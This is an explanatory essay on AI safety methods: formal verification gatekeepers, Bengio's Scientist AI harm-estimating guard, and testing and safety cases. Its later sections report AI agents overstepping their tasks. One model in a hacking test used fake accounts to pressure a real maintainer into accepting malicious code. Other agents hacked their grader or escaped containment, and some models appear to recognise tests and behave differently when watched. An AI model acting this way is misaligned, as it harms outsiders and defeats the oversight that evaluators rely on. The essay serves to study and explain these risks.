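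A deceptive AI could still exploit a bug in the checker, which is one reason to keep the checker small. It could also prove the wrong statement, particularly if people had asked it to translate their wishes into mathematics. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of ARIA's plan, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants tools that help people find gaps in these, for example by showing them unexpected cases that a specification would allow.

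### Code and hardware that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro build their proposal on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Necula's rules were simple rules about how programs handle data. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend them to requirements such as never helping anyone make a biological weapon.

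They would also build the checking into hardware. A processor would not run an AI program without a valid proof, a drone would not take off without one, and a DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence unless someone had proved it harmless. If anyone tampered with a device, it would erase the cryptographic keys it needs to operate. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and release it from drones. Devices at each stage would require a proof, so the plan would fail even if the terrorists had a powerful AI with no safeguards. The checks would therefore protect against malice as well as error, but only if nearly all dangerous equipment had them.

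The two proposals differ about neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open what kind of AI a gatekeeper supervises. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They argue that a network's advantage is in learning, and that another AI could then extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, much as a physicist turns an intuition about how objects fall into an equation. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that extracting everything a system knows might take an AI as capable as the dangerous ones that people want to control.

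The paper's full title calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks). The argument is that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it will stay safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a capable enough adversary may find it. That much is sound, but a proof can exist and still be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unsafe. A system may also stay safe in practice because nobody who could exploit its weakness ever gets access to it.

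### Neural networks

A neural network might well do the steering in a real car, and the verifier would then have to reason about the network. Most networks consist largely of simple sums followed by units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. A unit with input z outputs max(z, 0). Suppose a tiny network with two such units calculates the steering correction

c(x) = 0.2 × max(x, 0) − 0.2 × max(−x, 0)

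and the car's next offset is x − c(x) + w. This is the earlier steering rule in another form, so the car is just as safe as before.

One method of verification, bound propagation, passes ranges of numbers through the network. If x is between −10 and 10, each unit's output is between 0 and 10, so the correction is between −2 and 2. The next offset then appears to lie between −13 and 13, so the check fails. The range is too wide because it includes combinations that can't occur, such as a car that is 10 centimetres too far to the right and steers further right.

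Splitting the problem into cases removes those combinations. When x is between 0 and 10, the second unit outputs 0 and the correction is exactly 0.2x, so the next offset is 0.8x + w, which is between −1 and 9. When x is between −10 and 0, the next offset is between −9 and 1. Together, the two cases prove that the car stays within the limit.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units, tiny by current standards, could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Branch-and-bound verifiers reduce the work by first calculating rough ranges for large groups of cases, then splitting only the groups that fail. This often helps a great deal, but the work still grows exponentially in the worst case.

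Deciding what to verify is also hard. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, specifications for neural networks typically concern their inputs and outputs. A common example is robustness, which requires that small changes to an image not alter how the network classifies it. This specification is precise, but meeting it guarantees nothing about physical safety. Nobody has a formula that a verifier could use to check that a chatbot never gives harmful advice.

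A gatekeeper can avoid part of this difficulty by checking each action instead of the whole network, which takes the same calculation whatever the network's size. Suppose the car is 6 centimetres to the right and a huge, incomprehensible network proposes a correction of 1.2. The next offset will be 6 − 1.2 + w, which is between 3.8 and 5.8, so the gatekeeper allows it. If the network proposes steering 5 centimetres further right, the next offset could be 12, which is beyond the limit, so the gatekeeper uses the simple steering rule instead. That rule works from anywhere within the limit, so the car always has a safe option.

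This works because engineers know the safe region and have a backup that never leaves it. Dalrymple suggests running such checks during operation when a system could face too many situations to verify in advance. For harder problems, Ammann describes training another neural network to serve as the certificate. Someone still has to verify that the learned certificate holds everywhere it should, but verifying it can be much easier than finding one by hand.

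### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

From 2012 to 2017, the American military research agency DARPA ran the best-known practical test of verified software, a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The programme rebuilt the software of existing vehicles to withstand hackers, and didn't involve AI. *The HACMS program* (2017), by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, explains what the researchers proved and what they assumed.

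A "red team" of professional hackers first had six weeks with a small quadcopter and its source code. They connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a second group then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying programs.

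The researchers proved three main properties. The quadcopter's programs never misuse the computer's memory, a fault behind many successful attacks. The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorised sender. And if a valid message reaches the quadcopter, its motor controller eventually acts on it. The red team had another six weeks, again with full access to the source code and design documents, and failed to break in.

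The researchers then worked on Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter. The red team easily took over the original version but couldn't break into the new one. DARPA then gave the team access to the part of the computer that ran the camera. They could not get from there into any other system, even when they tried again in flight with two test pilots on board.

The camera test is the most relevant to AI. As Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the quadcopter used a verified microkernel, seL4, to separate its security-critical software from its camera software, which ran on ordinary, unverified Linux. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. The separation held even with hostile code running on the camera side. Developers could in principle confine an untrusted AI in the same way, without proving anything about the AI itself.

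HACMS is strong evidence that proofs can make complex machines much more secure, but the conditions were favourable. It is fairly easy to specify that strangers must not control a helicopter, and much harder to specify that a machine must not harm anyone. Fisher and colleagues also assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access. Their guarantee didn't cover radio jamming, which can stop messages from arriving. Attackers have got into some other verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware.

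### Proofs that AI writes

Verification has remained rare because it takes so much labor. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4 took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

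AI has begun to change this. The call cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 formal specifications. General-purpose language models were given only a specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. The success rate was 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the writer usually has to supply more of the proof. AI has since become far better at formal proof, as its recent results in mathematics show, so these figures understate what it can do now.

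In 2026, a team at the organisation that develops Lean went beyond benchmark tasks (Ammann, 2026, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*). The team had general-purpose AI rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back exactly the original data. Testing could not establish this for every possible file. But the theorem alone would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. Users also want smaller files, and security engineers want to know how the program handles maliciously altered ones, so each of these needs its own specification.

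Proofs may also improve how developers train AI to program. A model that earns its reward by passing tests can learn to pass just those tests, for example by storing the expected answers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that a proof checker is much harder to cheat because the program has to be correct in all cases. Proof checking removes one way of satisfying a fixed objective without doing what people want, although a program could still satisfy a specification that contains an error.

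### How ARIA changed its plan

Dalrymple also hoped that ARIA's original plan would persuade governments and companies that they could safely get most of what they wanted from advanced AI by using it only behind gatekeepers. In a simple game-theoretic model, cooperation was rational if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. To support this case, the programme would build a gatekeeper for at least one real application and show that it outperformed existing methods.

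ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, but in November 2025 it cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. In the interview about the change, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. He thought AI companies would probably develop most of the required abilities anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

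ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids, although existing projects could finish. It said on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it did so because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper can't protect the public from people who use an equally powerful AI without one.

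Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In a revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and gives priority to making society more resilient. The programme now concentrates first on cybersecurity. It has awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's call, teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent red team to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target.

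These changes are stronger evidence about timing than about whether gatekeepers can work. AI's ability to write proofs improved faster than ARIA had expected, which helps the technical side of the plan. But the same progress put powerful AI into wide use before anyone had demonstrated a gatekeeper in a major physical system. The new projects could make it much harder for an AI, or a person using one, to break into critical computers. They would protect less against an AI that has legitimate access and the wrong objective, unless that access also depends on proofs about what the AI will do with it.

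### An analogy with cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is starting with the definitions that such proofs would need. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. Goldwasser co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

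RESI takes the history of cryptography as its model. People once invented ciphers, waited for others to break them and patched the weaknesses. Modern cryptographers instead began by defining security precisely. Under one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length and receives one of them in encrypted form. The system is secure if the attacker can do little better than chance at telling which message was encrypted. Researchers then designed systems and proved that they meet such definitions, provided certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Some of these systems have withstood decades of attack by ever faster computers.

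The analogy with cryptography is encouraging because "secure" once seemed as vague as "safe" does now. It also shows that a useful guarantee can rest on an unproved assumption, as long as the assumption is explicit and many people have tried to refute it. But messages and ciphers are mathematical objects, so a cryptographer can define an attacker's success without describing the rest of the world. A definition of harm to people has to refer to their bodies, property and wishes, and proving anything about such harm requires a model of how a machine's actions affect these things.

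RESI plans to look for impossibility results as well as designs, and to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine several systems. A guarantee for each part need not hold for the whole. For example, two cars could each have a proof that they will stop before hitting any stationary object, and still collide head-on because neither proof covers an obstacle moving towards the car.

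## A cautious predictor that estimates the risk of harm

A gatekeeper's proof covers one world model, which people have to write or audit. Yoshua Bengio proposes a guard that would learn many theories of the world from data, estimate how likely another system's actions are to cause harm, and block the risky ones. He calls it Scientist AI because it would explain and predict, as a scientist does, but have no goals of its own. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), it could also help researchers build smarter AI more safely.

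### Why separate understanding from acting

Bengio shares Russell's worries that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to stay switched on and gain resources, and that models trained on human text may adopt human goals. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such imitation could explain why some AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs. Training on people's approval then rewards answers for their effect on people, which encourages flattery. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the resulting goal-seeking, which nobody chose, "implicit agency". Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) cites recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as cyberattacks.

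LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, says agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act. It wants to increase intelligence while limiting goals and means.

But answering a question is also an action. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an AI that is sealed in a box and can only answer questions, and points out that it might still persuade people to let it out. One of the paper's designs restricts the AI to a limited set of answers believed to be safe. Bengio would instead try to train a system that never forms a preference about getting out.

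LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the result of a match. The player can ensure the prediction is right by predicting defeat and then playing badly. A predictor has a similar incentive to make its predictions come true if its training score depends on what happens after it answers. LawZero would therefore train the predictor only on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the consequences of its answers, a requirement LawZero calls consequence-invariance.

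### From a statement to a blocked action

The core of the design, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. It might return 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". Its training data would separate facts, such as measurements and proved theorems, from records of what people said. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data would show only that the society said so, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the claim is true. This separation is meant to make the Predictor explain what people say rather than learn to talk like them.

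An Explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as "there will be heavy rain" when the question is whether a river will flood. Suppose heavy rain has a probability of 0.3, and the river floods with probability 0.5 after heavy rain and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of a flood is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, and the Predictor should also return 0.22 when asked about the flood directly. Training would penalise any difference between the two answers. As *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes, current language models get no such training, and earlier research found that their probabilities break even simpler rules.

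Before the system releases an answer, ordinary program code queries the Predictor for the probability of harm with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. The same kind of check could stop an AI agent from installing a dangerous software patch, even if a person had ordered it.

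### Three theories about a well

In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain about what people want but is assumed to know how actions change the world. Such a machine could know that the farmer doesn't want the well poisoned and still poison it because it was wrong about the soil. Scientist AI would be uncertain both about what people want and about physical facts such as the condition of the soil.

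Suppose the evidence leaves three possible theories about the clay layer between the farmer's field and the well. A theory's posterior probability is its probability after we use Bayes' rule to update on the evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the fertiliser poisons the well | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clay is intact | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
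| The clay is cracked | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| The clay is missing | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 |

The products add up to an average risk of about 2.3%. A guard with a limit of 3% would allow the fertiliser, but if the clay is missing, the risk is 90%.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the forecasts is like taking a vote, which the correct member may lose. Using the most alarming forecast never understates the risk, but a large enough committee will nearly always include someone who predicts disaster. The paper's theorems show how improbable a theory must be before a guard can safely ignore it.

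### A bound for independent data

The simplest theorem assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same source, like soil samples from randomly chosen spots. The guard finds the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. For the well, missing clay has the largest product, 0.018, so the estimate is 0.9. If more samples reduced the probability of missing clay to 0.004 and left cracked clay at 0.08, the product for missing clay would fall to 0.0036, below the 0.004 for cracked clay, and the estimate would drop to 0.05.

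Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. Write q for a theory's posterior probability and h for its harm probability. With enough independent data, the true theory τ* becomes the most probable one and stays so. If some other theory τ′ has the largest product, then

q(τ′) h(τ′) ≥ q(τ*) h(τ*)

Since q(τ′) is smaller than q(τ*), h(τ′) must be at least as large as h(τ*).

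The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so nobody using the rule could tell whether the guarantee had started to apply. Independent observations are also unrealistic for an AI agent, because what it has learned affects its actions and therefore what it observes next.

### A bound for data in general

Without independence, the true theory may never become the most probable, but it is unlikely to become much less probable than it was at the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.005. The proof uses the same mathematics as the risk score for the car in the roadworks, but the score is now 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. This score doesn't rise on average, so the chance that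 it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

The guard can therefore discard some theories. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guard always keeps the true theory and so never underestimates the probability of harm.

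For cracked clay the fraction is 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, and for missing clay it is 0.02/1 = 0.02. The estimate depends heavily on α:

| α | Theories kept | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | Intact, cracked and missing | 0.9 |
| Above 0.02, up to about 0.082 | Intact and cracked | 0.05 |
| Above about 0.082 | Intact | 0.001 |

Designers can't calculate the right α, because it depends on the prior of the true theory, and they don't know which theory is true. If that prior is 0.1, a 95% guarantee that the estimate is high enough requires an α below 0.005, which makes the estimate for the well 0.9. An α of 0.05 gives a guarantee of less than 50%. If there are a million theories with equal priors, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00000005, and a very improbable theory could then block an action.

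This caution makes the guard less useful. With a limit of 3%, estimates of 0.05 and 0.9 both block the fertiliser, although the clay is probably intact. If a better harvest is worth 10 to the farmer and a poisoned well is worth −100, using the fertiliser is worth about 10 − 2.3 = 7.7 on average, so a machine that maximised expected utility would use it. The theorem limits the risk of harm, but a guard that blocked everything would also stay within that limit. The theorem doesn't show that the guard leaves anyone better off, as Russell's definition of provably beneficial requires.

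### If the true theory is missing

Both theorems assume that the guard's theories include the true one, with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and a system that has only two theories, a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. As the tosses continue, the system keeps switching forever between being almost certain of one bias and almost certain of the other. Similarly, if none of the theories about the well includes an old drain under the field, the guard can't take the drain into account, however small α is. The 2026 safety paper makes the same assumption, but argues that theories written in mathematics, code and ordinary language could express every known scientific model.

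Two theories of harm can also make the same predictions until someone tampers with a sensor. In one theory, the sensor records harm whenever harm occurs. In the other, "harm" just means whatever the sensor records. If α is small enough, the guard is likely to keep both theories, so it could block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

### The exploding slot machine

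Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine without knowing what they pay. Each of the ten arms had a known list of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features paid, so there were 1,024 possible theories, all equally probable at the start. If a payout went above a set limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. The agent was therefore seeking the high payouts that made an action dangerous, as a company might when profit conflicts with safety. A game lasted at most 25 turns and ended early if the guard rejected every arm.

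They compared the two cautious rules with a guard that used the average risk and a "cheating" guard that knew the true theory. Over 10,000 games:

- The cheating guard allowed almost no explosions when its risk limit was strict, but many when the limit was 10% per turn. Small risks add up, and 25 turns at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion.
- The averaging guard also prevented explosions under strict limits. Under looser limits it allowed many, and it generally earned less than the cheating guard.
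- The rule for general data blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1 it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
- The rule for independent data, whose assumptions did not hold in this game, was about as cautious as the general rule with a small α.

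The cautious rules showed no clear advantage over averaging, but the test favoured averaging because the simulation drew each hidden list from exactly the probabilities that the guards started with. Caution should help more when the guards start with the wrong probabilities.

The theorem also guaranteed little at practical settings. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so there was no guarantee unless α was below about 0.001. At larger values, the rule still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for the safer arms. When an arm had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the rule with a large α usually underestimated that risk, which is the error a guard most needs to avoid.

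### Whether a predictor would stay free of goals

A Predictor good enough to forecast what schemers will do might become one itself. The 2026 safety paper answers this with a theorem about "dangerous" Predictors, which would cause some specified harm too often even with the guard in place. To do so, a Predictor would have to underestimate the risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, among Predictors chosen at random before training. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share. Then

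probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, but do not measure them. It is plausible that few random Predictors would do anything coordinated. C is harder to judge, because training favours Predictors that model the world well, and they might acquire goals along with that ability. Bengio and colleagues reply that training does not reward Predictors for the consequences of their predictions, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only by accident. They acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

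*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the related objection that developers can reward true answers only about things they can observe, and a system trained this way may be dishonest about everything else. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Explainer must put its reasons into words and the Predictor must give each one a probability, so a false reason would have to be consistent with all the others. They accept that this doesn't cover beliefs the system can't put into words.

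The AI that the predictor guards may still have goals or misuse the forecasts. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. It consulted a different predictive guard, SafePred, which returned a risk score of 0.0. The agent took this score as confirmation that it had met the procedural requirements and went ahead with its original plan.

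### Whether anyone can calculate the risk

A guard can easily compare three theories about clay, but it can't compare every theory of the world. Computing the posterior probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, and finding the set of theories to keep is harder still. The 2024 paper suggests training a neural network to estimate the answers. This would be fast, but the theorems don't account for the network's errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. The paper lists both problems as open, along with the question of how to limit excessive caution.

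Bengio and colleagues would handle such errors by adding safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. Their accuracy claims hold only as data and computing power grow without limit. Their guard uses a single probability of harm, which averages over theories, so for the well it would start from about 0.023. The 2024 bounds on the most cautious plausible theory therefore don't automatically apply to this guard. The safety theorem measures harm by what the data support. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor can miss it without violating the theorem.

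### Who defines harm

Designers would describe harmful outcomes in ordinary language, and the Predictor would consider several interpretations. For example, it could give some probability to the reading of "do not contaminate drinking water" that includes water for cattle. This offers some protection against vague wording, but none if the designers forget to mention water at all. Bengio and colleagues think deciding what counts as harm is a value judgement that people should make. LawZero adds that the Predictor could forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle without being motivated to uphold that principle.

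The guard could therefore catch a misstated objective, a mistaken approval or a harmful order, but only if the resulting harm is on the designers' list and the Predictor detects the danger. It would not correct a wrongful shutdown unless the designers had also made it assess the harm of stopping. The safety argument does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor.

### LawZero's work so far

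Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*, 2026). By July 2026, it had about 40 staff. Its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models, and it had not settled on a final product (Patriquin, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, 2026). Canada and Germany have since committed up to C$300 million, which will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada (Riehl, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

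LawZero's publications on Scientist AI are mainly theoretical. The 2026 safety paper states what the separation of facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions.

LawZero has also experimented on existing language models. Its researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity at one sentence, or added random noise there, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model that can detect this might also be able to detect when it is being trained. That would matter for any safety method that assumes a system behaves the same way in training and in use.

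LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI's first use will be to monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini and block actions whose estimated risk is too high.

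## Relying on training, testing and monitoring instead of proof

LawZero's guard is unfinished, and none of the theorems covers the systems it would monitor, which are already in wide use. A large language model has no written specification, no explicit prior over what people want, and far too many units for a verifier to check case by case. The companies that build these models therefore train them to behave well, test them, try to understand how they work internally, release them in stages and monitor them in use.

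Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The risk can never be exactly zero, but Amodei thinks the right choices can make it very small.

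### The case for measuring

This approach has the advantage of working on existing models. It also doesn't assume that people are rational. If a company tests an assistant with a thousand real users, some of them will give careless instructions or approve things they haven't read, so the test includes human error even if no one has modeled it mathematically.

Tests can also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, whereas a proof covers only the properties someone has written down. In July 2026, a test revealed that an AI had opened fake accounts and used them to badger a stranger. Before then, few people designing a hacking exercise would have thought to specify that the AI must not do this.

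The method also improves with use. Within three months, researchers had built 100 new test scenarios around that failure and tried them on eight models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down to study safety made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive or hack to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying safety on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can investigate why.

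### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/n, which gives the earlier figure of 1% for 300 trips without an accident.

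To show in this way that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If each task takes an agent a day and the testers run a thousand at a time, the testing will take more than eight years, and the model will be obsolete long before it ends. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total.

The trials must also be representative of the situations the system will meet. Testing a model on three million requests for cooking advice provides very little evidence about what it will do with a company's passwords.

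### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce them. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on something people can check.

As an invented example, suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its software and will accept one serious accident per million tasks. The safety case might make three claims:

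- the agent attempts something harmful in at most 1 task in 1,000;
- a monitor misses at most 1 attempt in 100;
- the computer system fails to contain at most 1 missed attempt in 10.

Multiplied together, these give one in a million. The evidence is much easier to collect than three million clean tasks. By the rule above, about 3,000 tasks without an attempt would support the claim about the agent, 300 staged attempts that the monitor catches would support the claim about the monitor, and 30 contained attempts would support the claim about the computer system. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the confidence in all three together is somewhat lower.)

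The multiplication is valid only if each failure rate still holds after the earlier safeguards have failed. Suppose the agent attempts harm mostly when it has wrongly concluded that the action is legitimate, and its written reasoning then persuades the monitor too. If the monitor misses half of these attempts, the accident rate is 1 in 20,000, fifty times the limit. The 300 staged attempts wouldn't reveal this if they didn't include such persuasive reasoning.

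### The July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found behaviour much like this in July 2026. In an AISI exercise, several models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The models had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters to find out how much they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs.

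In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project that had nothing to do with the exercise. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The attack did no harm. If the true rate of behavior this serious is one run in 43, testers who stopped after 20 runs would have had a 62% chance of never seeing it.

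Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulator. A long task produces more text than a model can work with at once, so the model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After sixteen, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. This instruction may have had less effect because it was in the model's own notes, whereas people would normally give it directly.

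When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for answering no. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files too. Another was that the dates were in 2026, which does not show that the environment was fake. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task.

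Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches convenient conclusions, because those models complete more tasks. If so, the developers made King Midas's mistake of asking for something other than what they wanted. They rewarded finished tasks and got a model that finishes them at a stranger's expense. The researchers call their evidence for this explanation indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

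Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during the company's own tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test had been set up incorrectly and the connection was real. A machine robust to human error would have to cope with people who sincerely tell it something false. The paper also shows how easily people can miss such failures in their own records. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A much wider search, of roughly 481 million, found no others as severe.

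The incident that most alarmed Amodei involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet.

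### Eight models, 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 was unusual by running eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasoning in runs where it stopped before trying.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
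|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
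| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

By the 3/n rule, GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs put its attack rate below 0.6%. But the model stopped mainly because an attack looked difficult, so the bound could fail if it met an easier target. OpenAI's later and more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attempted delivery in 7% and 32% of runs, which suggests that GPT-5.5's clean runs reflected a lack of ability as much as restraint.

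Opus 5.5's record looks better because the model stopped for the right reasons. Its 300 runs give a bound of 1%, but they covered only 100 scenarios, so the bound rises to 3% if repeats of the same scenario always turn out alike. Both bounds hold only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Models that recognise tests

That assumption is now doubtful. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as people intend). That possibility appeared far more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models, which attacked much less. So Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether Anthropic made the models better behaved or the models got better at noticing tests.

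Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model would attack in 10% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and never attacks in those. Testers will see attacks in 1% of tests. Running a million more would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be a tenth of the true rate.

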